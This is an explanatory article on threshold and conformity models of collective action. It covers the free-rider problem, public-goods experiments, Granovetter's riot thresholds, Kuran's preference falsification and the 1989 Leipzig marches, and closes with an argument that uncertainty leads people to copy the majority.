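# Threshold and Conformity Models of Collective Action Under High Uncertainty

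## The free-rider problem and why some groups cooperate anyway

Threshold and conformity models are mathematical models of how cooperation spreads through a group. Researchers use them to study protests, revolts and other joint efforts that benefit everyone in the group, including people who don't take part. In a threshold model, each person joins once a certain number or share of the others has joined. In a conformity model, each person does what most of the people around them are doing. In *Spontaneous cooperation for public goods*, Bruggeman, Sprik and Quax (2021) use a conformity model to argue that when nobody can work out the costs and benefits of taking part, turmoil alone can start a group cooperating. Standard theory, by contrast, predicts that large groups will mostly fail to cooperate unless someone makes them.

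### Why contributing does not pay

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to provide it. Examples include street lighting, national defence and clean air. Calling something a public good does not imply approval of it, and the group can be any set of people with a common interest. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, counted a tariff as a public good for the industry that wants it, and the removal of the same tariff as a public good for that industry's customers. Bruggeman and Sprik (2021), in *Cooperation for public goods under uncertainty*, give the example of football fans looking for a fight, for whom the public good is the humiliation of the other side.

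In this literature, people cooperate when they contribute to the public good at some personal sacrifice, and defect when they don't contribute. A free rider defects but still enjoys the good.

David Hume wrote in 1739–40 that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can see that the project will fail if either holds back. He thought a thousand people would never manage it, because each would look for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces the idea from Plato and Hobbes through Hume to the economist Mancur Olson, whose 1965 book was the first devoted to it.

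Olson argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational and self-interested and they all agree about the goal and how to reach it. Social scientists had commonly assumed that such a group would act much as a single person would. Olson started from a competitive market, where all the firms in an industry would like a higher price. The price would rise if they all produced less, but any one firm that cut its output would sell less at practically the same price. An association that lobbies the government for price supports has the same problem with its members. A firm that stops paying its dues saves the money, hardly changes the association's chances, and still gets the higher price if the lobbying works.

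Olson argued that a sensible member of a large association would stop paying even knowing that it will collapse if everybody does the same. In a large group nobody notices one missing payment, so one person's withdrawal does not drive anyone else out. Olson's test case was the state, which can call on patriotism, ideology and a shared culture, and which supplies law and order that nobody can do without. Yet no major state in modern history has lived on voluntary contributions, and all of them levy taxes.

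Much hangs on the claim that nobody notices. Threshold models apply where people do see who has joined, and respond to it.

Olson allowed some exceptions to the free-rider problem. Small groups may voluntarily provide some of a public good, though usually less than would be best for them. He also conceded that a group of altruistic or irrational people might act in its common interest, but thought this possibility usually had no practical importance. Most later work on conditional cooperation and conformity in effect challenges that last judgement.

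Game theorists reduce the problem to a simple game. Each of *n* people holds one unit of money. Whoever cooperates puts their unit into a common pot, the pot grows by a factor *r*, and everybody takes an equal share of it, whether or not they paid in. Let *N* be the number of *other* people who cooperate. The standard payoffs, which Bruggeman and colleagues take from Perc, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, are then:

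- for a cooperator, *r*(*N* + 1)/*n* − 1
- for a defector, *rN*/*n*

The cooperator's payoff includes *N* + 1 because their own unit adds to the pot, and −1 because they gave up that unit. Subtracting the second line from the first gives *r*/*n* − 1, the change in a person's payoff from cooperating instead of defecting. Because *N* cancels, cooperating loses money whenever *r* is smaller than *n*, however many others cooperate. If *r* is also larger than 1, each contribution is worth more to the group than it costs, so a dilemma exists whenever *r* lies between 1 and *n*.

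With five people and *r* = 3, the payoffs are these:

| Others who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Payoff from defecting | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

In every column of the table, defecting earns a person 0.4 more than cooperating. If all five people defect, they earn nothing, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. Someone who deserts a fully cooperating group gains 0.4 and reduces the payoff of each of the other four by 0.6. On the left-hand side of the table, which matters most for what follows, a lone cooperator loses 0.4 and gives everyone else 0.6. But two cooperators earn 0.2 each, which is better than universal defection, even though the three free riders earn 1.2 each.

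The free-rider problem gets worse as groups grow, as Olson argued. If *r* stays at 3 and the group grows to a thousand, a contributor gets back 0.003 of each unit they contribute.

Some free-rider problems are less stark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who would gladly avoid paying their share of a police force funded by millions, but might join a local patrol if there were no police. In the standard game, however, defecting is better at every value of *N*, which makes it a hard test for any theory of cooperation.

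### People who cooperate if others do

Players who cared only about their own money would contribute nothing in this game. In experiments, people contribute a fair amount, at least at first. This seems to be partly because many of them are conditional cooperators, who are willing to contribute if enough others do.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured directly how people's contributions depend on what others give. At the University of Zurich, they put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or invest in a joint project. Each token invested paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the investor lost 0.6 on balance while the group as a whole received 1.6. Without knowing what the others had done, each student chose an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible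 average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll then picked one member of each group, whose contribution was set by applying their table to the ordinary contributions of the other three. Since either decision might count, the students had reason to take both seriously. They knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

A purely selfish student would write 0 in all 21 rows, and 13 of the 44 (about 30%) did. Twenty-two (50%) were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others contributed more. Six (14%) roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these descriptions.

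Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest leaned towards giving less, and just 11.9% of all 22 people's entries were higher than the average they were responding to. Fischbacher and colleagues inferred that if people keep giving slightly less than the group's average, and some give nothing at all, contributions will spiral downwards when the game is repeated. Experimenters see this decline in almost all repeated public-goods games.

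The result has held up well, although it came from a small sample of 44 students. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and again found conditional cooperation to be the predominant pattern. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports their shares as 61.3% conditional cooperators and 19.2% free riders. It is less certain what the tables measure. Some people may be confused about the game, and players fill in rather similar tables when they face computers and nobody else can benefit. *What are the equilibria in linear public-good experiments?* (Wolff, 2017) tried to limit confusion by inviting only people who had already taken part in a public-good experiment and at least four others. In the three-person version, 60% were still conditional cooperators.

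Conditional cooperators want to do whatever the others do, so a group of them can sustain either full contribution or none. Suppose that all five people in the example above are conditional cooperators. If four of them contribute, the fifth contributes too and forgoes the extra 0.4 from free riding. The same is true of each of them, so "all contribute" can persist. With the same people and payoffs, "none contributes" can also persist, because nobody wants to be the only contributor. Wolff makes the more general point that among perfect conditional cooperators, any common level of giving, from nothing to everything, is a Nash equilibrium, a state that no one wants to leave while the others stay where they are.

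Real groups are more mixed. To find out how often they have more than one equilibrium, Wolff combined the participants' tables into every possible three-person group. Of these groups, 38% had several equilibria, and in about 21% the equilibria included both universal defection and an outcome in which members gave at least 80% of their money on average. A sizeable minority of groups could therefore cooperate if they got off to the right start. In 60%, universal defection was the only equilibrium, at least in a single round with a fairly modest return.

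Field evidence indicates that early contributions affect later cooperation. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) ran a public-goods game with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. Participants played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. In each round they received 12 lempiras, in a region where a typical cash income is about 50 lempiras a day, and chose how much to put into a pot that the experimenters doubled and divided equally. After the third round, contributions separated visibly into a high and a low cluster, and players seldom moved between them. When about 60% of players gave more than the average in the early rounds, cooperation was very likely to be high at the end.

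Papamichalis and colleagues treat that 60% as a critical mass, the share of cooperators beyond which cooperation grows by itself. They also estimated how people responded to their group's giving in the previous round, controlling for each person's own habits to separate this response from differences in generosity. A change in the group's giving shifted a person's next contribution almost one for one. But "grows" may be too strong a word, because average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6 over the ten rounds, and players dropped from the high path to the low one more often than they climbed back. A good start in these villages seems to have protected cooperation from decay more than it helped cooperation spread.

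If both outcomes can last, the important question is how a group gets from one to the other, and conditional cooperators do not help with the first step. Bruggeman and Sprik ask, "Who would start?" Whoever does will pay for everyone else's benefit until others follow, and may be taken for a sucker, which people dislike regardless of the money.

### The usual remedies, and cases without them

Groups can get people to contribute through norms, reputation and selective incentives. When contributing is the norm, members expect it of one another and think badly of those who hold back. When people have reputations, a known free rider risks losing others' help later. Selective incentives are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person contributed, such as cheap insurance for union members or penalties for not paying tax. Olson thought large groups needed them.

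All of these take time and depend on reliable information. Members have to agree on a norm, see who contributed, and pass that information on fairly accurately, and some of them have to make the effort to reward contributors and punish free riders. The Dictionary of Economics entry on collective action says that even when it does occur, it "usually takes quite some time".

Yet some groups seem to cooperate without any of this. Bruggeman and colleagues point to people who help one another immediately in a disaster, street fights that break out between groups of young men, and revolts that nobody organised. The revolts include those in East Germany and Romania in 1989, and in Tunisia, where a revolution began after a street vendor set himself on fire in December 2010. People in these situations may not know each other, and so have no reputations to protect. A dictatorship can also prevent its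 critics from organising beforehand, which rules out most systems of reward and punishment.

Participants also cannot do the calculations in the table above, because they do not know how many others will turn out, what the effort will achieve or, as Bruggeman and Sprik note, whether they will get hurt. This is a problem for Olson's explanation and for explanations in which people weigh what they will gain by joining.

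Bruggeman and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations. They use mathematics and simulation, leaving empirical testing for later, and how unorganised a particular revolt was is open to argument. But if even a few of the cases are as they describe, large numbers of people have contributed to a public good, at some risk to themselves, with no one in a position to reward or punish them. Conditional cooperation can explain why people joined once the street was full. For those who went first, Bruggeman and colleagues propose an explanation closer to accident, in which a few people, in the confusion, depart from what everyone around them is doing, and the rest, who are following the majority, may end up following them.

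## Joining once enough others have joined

People differ in how many others must join before they will. One person may join a protest of ten, while another waits until the square is full. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) works out what a group will do when its members differ in this way. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join first. It is the point at which the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived costs.

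His running example was a riot. The police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a large crowd, so people with a lot to lose wait until the crowd is large before joining. An instigator has a threshold of zero and will riot alone. People who would never join have a threshold of 100%.

In the standard public-goods game, someone who cares only about money never contributes, however many others do. Thresholds arise where joining gets safer or more useful as numbers grow, or where people dislike being the only one to contribute. Granovetter applied the idea to strikes, birth control and walking out of dull lectures, not all of which involve a public good. People may also produce an outcome they don't like. He cited interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing was right or much want to do it, but joined in because they would have lost status by hanging back.

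### From thresholds to turnout

Suppose that people decide in rounds. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the group who have joined by round *t*, and *F*(*x*) the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

If 60% have joined so far, the people who will have joined by the next round are those with thresholds of 60% or less. The process stops at a fixed point, *r* = *F*(*r*), where everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. In this simple version nobody leaves, so the share who have joined never falls and always settles.

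Granovetter imagined 100 people milling around in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0, the instigator, breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by another with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

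The two crowds differ by only one person, and their average thresholds are 49.5 and 49.51. Yet newspapers would probably describe the first as a gang of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Because a quiet crowd may be only one person short of a riot, Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what people want from what their group ends up doing.

The second crowd's outcome is also very easy to change. If any bystander threw a stone by mistake, there would be two rioters, the people waiting for two would join, and the rest would follow. Full participation is a fixed point for this crowd too, but the crowd can't reach it from zero rioters without such a mistake.

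Granovetter took the idea of a threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling, in whose segregation models of the early 1970s residents left a neighbourhood once enough others of their own colour had left. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* explains that Schelling looked for every level of participation that could last, and found that there may be several, while Granovetter asked which one a group would reach if nobody had joined yet. Granovetter's question is more useful for explaining how cooperation begins.

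Crowds with perfectly evenly spaced thresholds are unusual, so Granovetter also tried a normal distribution, in which most people are near the average and a few are far from it. He kept the average threshold at 25 out of 100 and varied the spread (the standard deviation). As the spread increased, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a spread of roughly 12.2.

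Putting spreads of 12 and 13 into the equation shows how this happens. The table gives the number of people, out of 100, who have joined by each round.

| Round | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of 12 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Spread of 13 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 16 | 45 | 100 |

A wider spread puts a few more people at the low end, where the riot has to start. With a spread of 12, each round brings in too few newcomers to draw many more, and the riot stalls at four people. With a spread of 13, it just gets past the point where it would have stalled. For several rounds, an observer could hardly tell the two crowds apart. Widening the spread further beyond the critical value reduces turnout again, towards 50, because it also adds people who will never join.

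Granovetter had no evidence that real thresholds follow either pattern, and he chose the examples partly because they are easy to calculate. The full riot in the evenly distributed crowd is especially sensitive to who happens to be present. He imagined a city with equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99, where crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of these crowds have no instigator, so nobody riots. Another 14% have one instigator and nobody with threshold 1, so only the instigator riots. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that exactly matched the population. Two cities with identical populations can have quite different histories of rioting by chance alone.

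### Who pays the start-up costs

A threshold sums up a person's costs and benefits but doesn't show where they come from. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, examined one source, the amount that each further contribution adds to the public good. Returns can decelerate, so that the first contributions provide most of the good and later ones add less and less, or accelerate, so that the first contributions add almost nothing and later ones add a lot.

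One of their examples is calling city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class district, the first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70%, and the next four raise it to 80%, 85%, 88% and 90%. In a poor district with little political influence, it takes 20 calls to reach a 1% chance, 40 to reach 10% and 60 to reach 90%.

Oliver and colleagues assumed that people decide in turn, and that each contributes if the expected benefit at that moment outweighs the burden. The condition is *P*′(*r*) > *k*/*V*, where *P*′(*r*) is the rise in the chance of success from one more contribution, *k* is the burden of contributing, and *V* is the value of success to that person. Suppose everyone in both districts values a mended road at fifty times the trouble of a call. A call is then worth making if it raises the chance of a repair by more than 2 percentage points. In the middle-class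 district, each of the first five calls does so, and the sixth raises it by exactly 2 points. In the poor district, the first 20 calls add an average of 0.05 points each and the next 20 add 0.45 each, so nobody rings. The last 20 calls add 4 points each, so all of them would be worth making if forty people had already rung.

Collective action has a start-up problem when returns accelerate. If people are also similar and not very rich, Oliver and colleagues expected "a lot of nothing going on". But if people do make the early contributions, each one makes the next more attractive and participation snowballs.

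The standard public-goods game has constant returns. *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (Oliver and Marwell, 2001) describes how later work connected accelerating and decelerating returns to other well-known games. Accelerating returns create an assurance game, in which each person wants to contribute if enough others will. Decelerating returns create a game of chicken. For example, each person hopes that somebody else will call city hall about a pothole, but would rather call than leave it unrepaired. Threshold models fit the assurance game much better, because in the game of chicken each call makes the next person less likely to call.

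Oliver and colleagues looked for someone who would pay the start-up costs among the people furthest from the average. They imagined a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose school is about to close. The closure would take $20,000 off the value of each home, and a $100,000 legal fight would certainly prevent it. No ordinary homeowner would pay $100,000 to save $20,000. But a developer who owned 50 of the houses would stand to lose $1 million, and would come out $900,000 ahead after paying the whole legal bill.

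Oliver and colleagues used "critical mass" to mean the people who are unusually interested in a collective good or have unusually large resources to contribute. Most later writers, like Papamichalis and colleagues, use the phrase to mean a tipping point, and Oliver and Marwell object that this covers only half of what they meant. In their account, the critical mass sets off wider cooperation when returns accelerate, but when returns decelerate it provides the good itself and everyone else free-rides.

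The work culminated in a 1993 book by Marwell and Oliver, *The Critical Mass in Collective Action*. Besides rich or keen individuals, they modelled organisers, who spend their own time contacting people and getting them to agree to contribute together. Centola (2013) calls the theory the most significant response to Olson's argument about large groups. However, Oliver and Marwell concede Olson's point that a rational person won't make a contribution with no noticeable effect. They dispute only whether contributions to large groups usually have no noticeable effect. Their answer to the start-up problem also depends on finding a developer or an organiser.

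### Discontent that people hide

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) applied thresholds to revolutions and asked why they so often take everyone by surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the opposition from exile, privately doubted that it could topple the Shah. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that men of his age would not live to see the revolution in Russia, which began within weeks.

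In Kuran's explanation, people who dislike a government hide the fact while the opposition looks weak, which he called preference falsification. Each person has a private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which they show to others. They choose the public one by weighing the rewards of supporting a side against the loss of integrity from pretending. The rewards, such as comradeship and standing, increase with the number of people on that side. The loss of integrity increases with the gap between what they claim to believe and what they really think. A person's threshold is the size the opposition must reach before they will publicly support it. People who hate the government most have the lowest thresholds.

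In one of Kuran's examples everybody supports the government in public. If people came to believe that a tenth of the population was in opposition, fewer than a tenth would be willing to join it, and the opposition would shrink back to nothing. If they came to believe that the figure was above a fifth, more people would come out than anyone had expected. That would draw in others until the government had no supporters left. The critical mass here is a fifth. (Kuran counted people by their influence, so an army officer in the capital weighs more than a peasant in a remote village.)

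Private discontent can grow for years without any visible change. In another of Kuran's examples, 20% of the population have come to want exactly what the opposition wants, but the government still enjoys unanimous public support because none of them gains by being the first to say so. Kuran used this to criticise theories in which misery or frustration leads directly to revolt. Such theories can explain why people would welcome a revolution, but not why any of them would act before the others.

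Kuran accepted Olson's premise that one person's support has a negligible effect on who governs, so he left the benefits of a new regime out of the decision to join. People in his model join for the sake of their reputation and their conscience. The reputational rewards are selective incentives because they go only to those who take a side, and they get larger as that side grows. The free-rider problem disappears because people are no longer contributing to obtain the public good.

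The surprises are good evidence that both outsiders and insiders misjudged these regimes. They are weaker evidence for Kuran's explanation, since a revolution would also be surprising if people had been fairly content and then quickly changed their minds. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing what people privately thought beforehand, which is very hard to find out in a dictatorship.

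### The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig

In 1991 Kuran extended the argument to the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. The best-documented case is probably Leipzig, where people marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays in the autumn of 1989. According to the museum Runde Ecke Leipzig, about 5,000 took part on 25 September (*September 25, 1989*) and up to 20,000 a week later (*October 2, 1989*). On 9 October around 70,000 marched, despite the danger that the army would intervene (Chronik der Wende, *The Fall of the Wall*). Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

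This looks like a threshold cascade, with each crowd large enough to bring out the next group of more cautious people. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, explained the growth differently. She studied 42 Monday demonstrations, in five cycles between 1989 and 1991, and treated them as a source of information. Each East German knew a little about how bad the regime was. When many more people marched than expected, especially people with moderate views, everyone else learned that their own bad experiences were widely shared. In Kuran's model, larger crowds make dissent less risky, whereas in Lohmann's they change what people believe about the government. Her account also covers the later decline, since the marches slowly died out as they had less new information to reveal. Granovetter's simple version doesn't explain the decline, because people in it never stop participating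 once they have joined.

Opp, Voss and Gern offered a third explanation in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995). They argued that people protested because they overestimated their own influence, and stressed that no group had organised the gathering of 9 October. In their survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, many believed their own participation had made a difference.

Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, replied that these people answered after the revolution had succeeded, when it was easy to remember having felt influential. She also showed that people may take part even if they don't overestimate their influence. Suppose that at least three people out of ten must revolt for the regime to fall, that each values its fall at 1, and that each has a private cost of taking part somewhere between 0 and 1. A person should join if their cost is below the chance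 that exactly two others will join, since only then does their choice decide the outcome. This condition has three solutions. In one, nobody joins. In the others, each person joins with a probability of about 4% or about 28%. The same ten people, with accurate beliefs, could therefore have a revolt or no revolt. If everyone overestimates their influence by a tenth, the 28% rises only to 30%, and the 4% falls slightly.

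Lohmann admitted that huge turnouts challenge this kind of theory. One marcher among 70,000 has almost no chance of being decisive, so her small example does not simply scale up to Leipzig. Opp answered that researchers can learn more about protesters' real attitudes from surveys than from a formal model with unrealistic assumptions.

The turnout figures can't show which explanation is right, because they would have risen in much the same way whether people were responding to safety in numbers, news about the regime or exaggerated hopes, or had simply noticed that the police let the previous week's marchers go home. The figures are evidence against the view that organisers have to gather a crowd first. Dale, in *East Germany 1989*, reports that Opp and his colleagues found opposition groups had very little success in getting others to protest. The churches did help, though, because their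 weekly prayers for peace gave people a time, a place and a fairly safe excuse for being there.

### Finding thresholds before the event

Researchers usually work out people's thresholds after the event, which makes the idea hard to test. Granovetter suggested inferring them from the order in which people acted, so the fortieth villager to adopt a new practice would have a threshold of 39. He admitted that this is tautological, since thresholds inferred this way will fit any sequence of events. The method would assign thresholds even to people who put up their umbrellas one after another in a shower without looking at anyone else.

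The best reply is to use thresholds from one place to predict what happens in another. Granovetter reported that David Dozier tried this with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her circumstances. He then predicted the thresholds of women in the other five villages and used them to run the model. The model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when circumstances explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many predictions close to perfect. But some of the circumstances could only have been measured after the women had made their choices, so these were not quite predictions. Researchers have since measured thresholds for joining protests more directly.

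The model also depends on people knowing how many others have joined. Oliver and colleagues assumed that everyone knows exactly what has been contributed so far, and conceded that this is often unrealistic. The 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles included more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days, and nobody could have seen them all. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, the riot ends if just one person, the one with threshold 1, fails to notice the broken window.

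Granovetter thought the model would still work despite most errors of this kind. If everybody overestimates the crowd by the same amount, they act as if their thresholds were slightly lower, and the outcome can be calculated in the same way. Someone with a threshold of 17% who can't distinguish 15% from 20% will behave like someone with a threshold of 15%. Random errors are more serious, and the harm they do depends on how fragile the outcome already was. People also don't need to know who joined or in what order. In *Threshold models of consumer demand* (Granovetter and Soong, 1986), buyers need to know only the total sold in the previous period.

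Hidden information is central to Kuran's and Lohmann's accounts, so they are less exposed to this objection, but they can lead people to overestimate the power of information. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, observes that cascade models make protest look like an assurance game that people can solve once information is easy enough to get, and that this encouraged a popular belief that social media would bring down repressive governments. In Kuran's model, better information can start a revolution only if discontent is already widespread. In one of his examples, no belief about the size of the opposition, however exaggerated, could start one.

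### Someone has to go first

If nobody has a threshold of zero, collective action never starts. Granovetter took people's thresholds as given and did not try to explain why anyone would be an instigator. A large population may always have a few instigators, but saying that a revolt began because somebody was willing to begin it doesn't explain much.

Attempts to fill the gap mostly add something to the model. Oliver and colleagues add their developer, who has enough at stake to pay for everyone. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, adds a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to convince the public that hostility to the government is widespread. The vanguard can make a revolution possible, but the model still has another equilibrium in which one never happens. Sometimes events get a protest started instead. On 25 September 1989, according to Runde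 Ecke Leipzig, police had blocked the roads to the market after the prayers for peace, so the crowd from the church moved to another square, joined people waiting in the side streets, and marched along the ring road for the first time. At least some of these marchers may not have intended to start anything.

In a model the sociologist Michael Macy published in 1991, collective action can start without heroes or blocked roads. People learn their thresholds from experience, becoming readier to join again after a good result and less ready after a bad one. Their choices are also partly random. As Oliver and Marwell describe Macy's work, dissatisfied people experiment, and now and then several happen to contribute at the same time. If there are enough of them to get past the start-up stage, they are rewarded and continue, whereas a lone contributor gets nothing and gives up. Groups that come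 to cooperate end up divided into permanent contributors and permanent free riders.

Oliver and Marwell regard this as a major advance, but they complain that Macy did not compare learners with calculating individuals under the same returns, so it is hard to know how much the learning matters. Luck seems at least as important, because a few simultaneous accidents can carry a group over a gap that no sequence of sensible individual decisions would cross, as with the stray stone in Granovetter's second crowd.

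However, learning takes repeated attempts, and a sudden revolt or street fight may allow only one. Granovetter's version is no easier to apply in these situations, because people can find their thresholds only if they have some idea of the benefits and costs. People who have no idea of either can still see what those around them are doing.

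## Following the majority when payoffs are unknown

Bruggeman and colleagues base their model on what they call conformism, the habit of adopting the behaviour of the majority of one's neighbours because the majority does it. Neighbours are the people whose behaviour a person can see and responds to, so in a packed square they may be a dozen strangers.

A strict conformist joins once more than half of their neighbours have joined. Unlike Granovetter's thresholds, this threshold doesn't depend on what a person stands to gain or lose, so people can apply it even if they know nothing about their payoffs.

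### How strongly people copy

*Conformity in mate choice* lists three definitions of conformity that researchers use. Some researchers mean any tendency to copy the majority. Others mean "Aschian" conformity, after the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people override their own knowledge or preference because others act differently. The most popular definition, from the cultural evolution researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, is the "disproportionately likely" adoption of the most common behaviour.

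Suppose that 60% of a crowd are shouting slogans. A newcomer who copies one person at random has a 60% chance of shouting. This rule, called proportional copying, leaves the share of shouters unchanged on average. Another newcomer looks at three people at random and does what at least two of them are doing. If *p* is the share of shouters, this newcomer shouts with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is 64.8% when *p* is 60%. The table compares these two rules with strict majority-following by someone who can see the whole crowd.

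| Share already shouting | 10% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one person at random | 10% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Copy the majority of three | 3% | 35% | 65% | 97% |
| Copy the majority of everyone | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If everybody uses the three-person rule every round, the 60% grows to 65%, 72%, 80% and then 90%. On a graph, the rule gives an S-shaped curve, which researchers look for as a sign of disproportionate copying. According to *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, groups that copy this way should settle on one behaviour and then resist alternatives.

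Conformity therefore protects cooperation when it is common and suppresses it when it is rare. If 10 people in a crowd of 100 cooperate and everyone copies one randomly chosen person, the number of cooperators stays at 10 on average. If everyone instead follows the majority of three randomly chosen people, the number falls to about three after one round.

### Other reasons for doing what others do

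Conditional cooperators, like conformists, respond to their neighbours, but they care about fairness or the return on their contribution. Suppose that three other players give 0, 0 and 18 tokens to a joint project. A conditional cooperator who matches the average gives 6, while a conformist gives nothing, as most of the others did. The two are harder to tell apart when the choice is yes or no, and in *Intergroup violence in bursts*, Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak treat conditional cooperators as people who conform to their average neighbour. But a conformist would also follow the majority where fairness and returns are irrelevant, such as in choosing which side of the square to stand on.

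Some people copy whoever is doing best. In the five-person game with *r* = 3, if four people cooperate and one doesn't, the cooperators earn 1.4 each and the free rider earns 2.4. A newcomer who copies the top earner will defect, while a conformist will cooperate like the other four. Because a free rider always earns more than a cooperator in the same group, copying the top earner spreads defection. In the first moments of a street fight, however, nobody has succeeded yet, so people can't choose whom to copy by success.

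People may also treat others' choices as evidence. If most of a theatre audience hurries out, someone who gets up because they infer there is a fire will sit down again on learning that one person left to catch a train and the rest followed. A conformist would still leave, because most of the audience is leaving. Economists call it an informational cascade when people keep following earlier choices and ignore what they know themselves. In Lohmann's account of Leipzig, people also draw conclusions from turnout, but the marchers add information of their own.

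Finally, a worker may join a strike because colleagues would shun a strike-breaker. This worker is obeying a norm for fear of punishment, and would keep working if nobody could find out. A conformist needs to see what the others are doing, but would follow them even if nobody were watching.

### The argument from uncertainty

Bruggeman and his co-authors argue from uncertainty to conformity in three steps:

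1. In a sudden confrontation, people cannot estimate the costs of contributing, the benefits or the chance of success.
2. People who cannot estimate their payoffs copy those around them.
3. So people in a sudden confrontation follow the majority of their neighbours, even when contributing is costly.

It is plausible that people can't put figures on their payoffs. Bruggeman and Sprik point out that participants don't know how much their joint effort will multiply their contributions, and in a large group can't see everyone who is cooperating. In their account, though, people must still believe that cooperation is the more valuable option, or they won't cooperate whatever their neighbours do.

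But a person can be very unsure of the amounts and still know which option is better for them. In the standard game, defecting earns a player 1 − *r*/*n* more than cooperating, however many others cooperate. A player who doesn't know how many others will cooperate, and has only a vague idea of *r*, still has reason to free ride if they are sure that *r* is smaller than *n*. Similarly, a bystander with no idea who will win a brawl may be fairly certain that it is safer to stand back. Uncertainty removes the reason to free ride only if it also keeps people from knowing which option is better for them.

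The argument depends mainly on the claim that unsure people copy their neighbours. Bruggeman and colleagues defend this claim partly on evolutionary grounds, arguing that our ancestors lived in groups for millions of years and that conformity must have benefited them on average when they could not foresee what they would gain or lose. Bruggeman and Sprik accept that conformity may still turn out badly on a particular occasion. In both papers, people must also identify with the group or its goal, which explains why a protester copies other protesters and not the police.

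### What people do when they are unsure

The best evidence that unsure people copy comes from Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*. They ran four experiments with 255 people, nearly all of them students at the University of St Andrews, who earned £5 plus up to £5 more for good performance. In one experiment, 57 participants looked at a picture of two shapes for four seconds and decided whether they were the same shape seen from different angles. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7, saw how 4, 8 or 12 other people had supposedly answered, and then answered again. (The researchers made up most of these answers. They told participants that only the trials with genuine ones would affect their pay, but not which trials those were.)

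Participants were more likely to switch answers when they had little confidence in their first answer and when more of the others disagreed. A similar experiment, in which 99 people judged which of two sites had more apples, gave the same result. In the remaining two experiments, participants chose between seeing other people's answers and examining the problem themselves at a cost. They chose to see other people's answers more often when the problem was hard, when examining it was expensive, and when more people had answered.

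Morgan and colleagues found the S-shaped curve of disproportionate copying only when participants had low confidence and saw many other answers. Even then, a bare majority was not enough to sway them, because they gave extra weight to their own judgement. Bruggeman and colleagues assume people are easier to sway. With the values they normally use for cooperation and defection, a person leans towards joining once more than a third of their neighbours have joined.

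Copying made sense in these experiments because people with low confidence were more often wrong. A majority is also good evidence if its members judge independently and do better than chance. Suppose each person is right 60% of the time and both answers are equally likely to begin with. If eight people choose one answer and four choose the other, the odds are about five to one that the eight are right.

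A crowd facing the police meets neither condition, because conformists don't judge independently and there may be no single right answer for them to find. Whether two shapes match is the same for everyone, but running at a police line may be a reasonable risk for a fit twenty-year-old and a terrible one for someone with a bad knee. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* (Efferson, Lalive et al., 2016) makes the general point that conformity helps when the same behaviour is best for the learner and the people they copy, and does harm otherwise. Morgan's participants were also trying to get the answer right for themselves, and none of them had to give anything up for anyone else.

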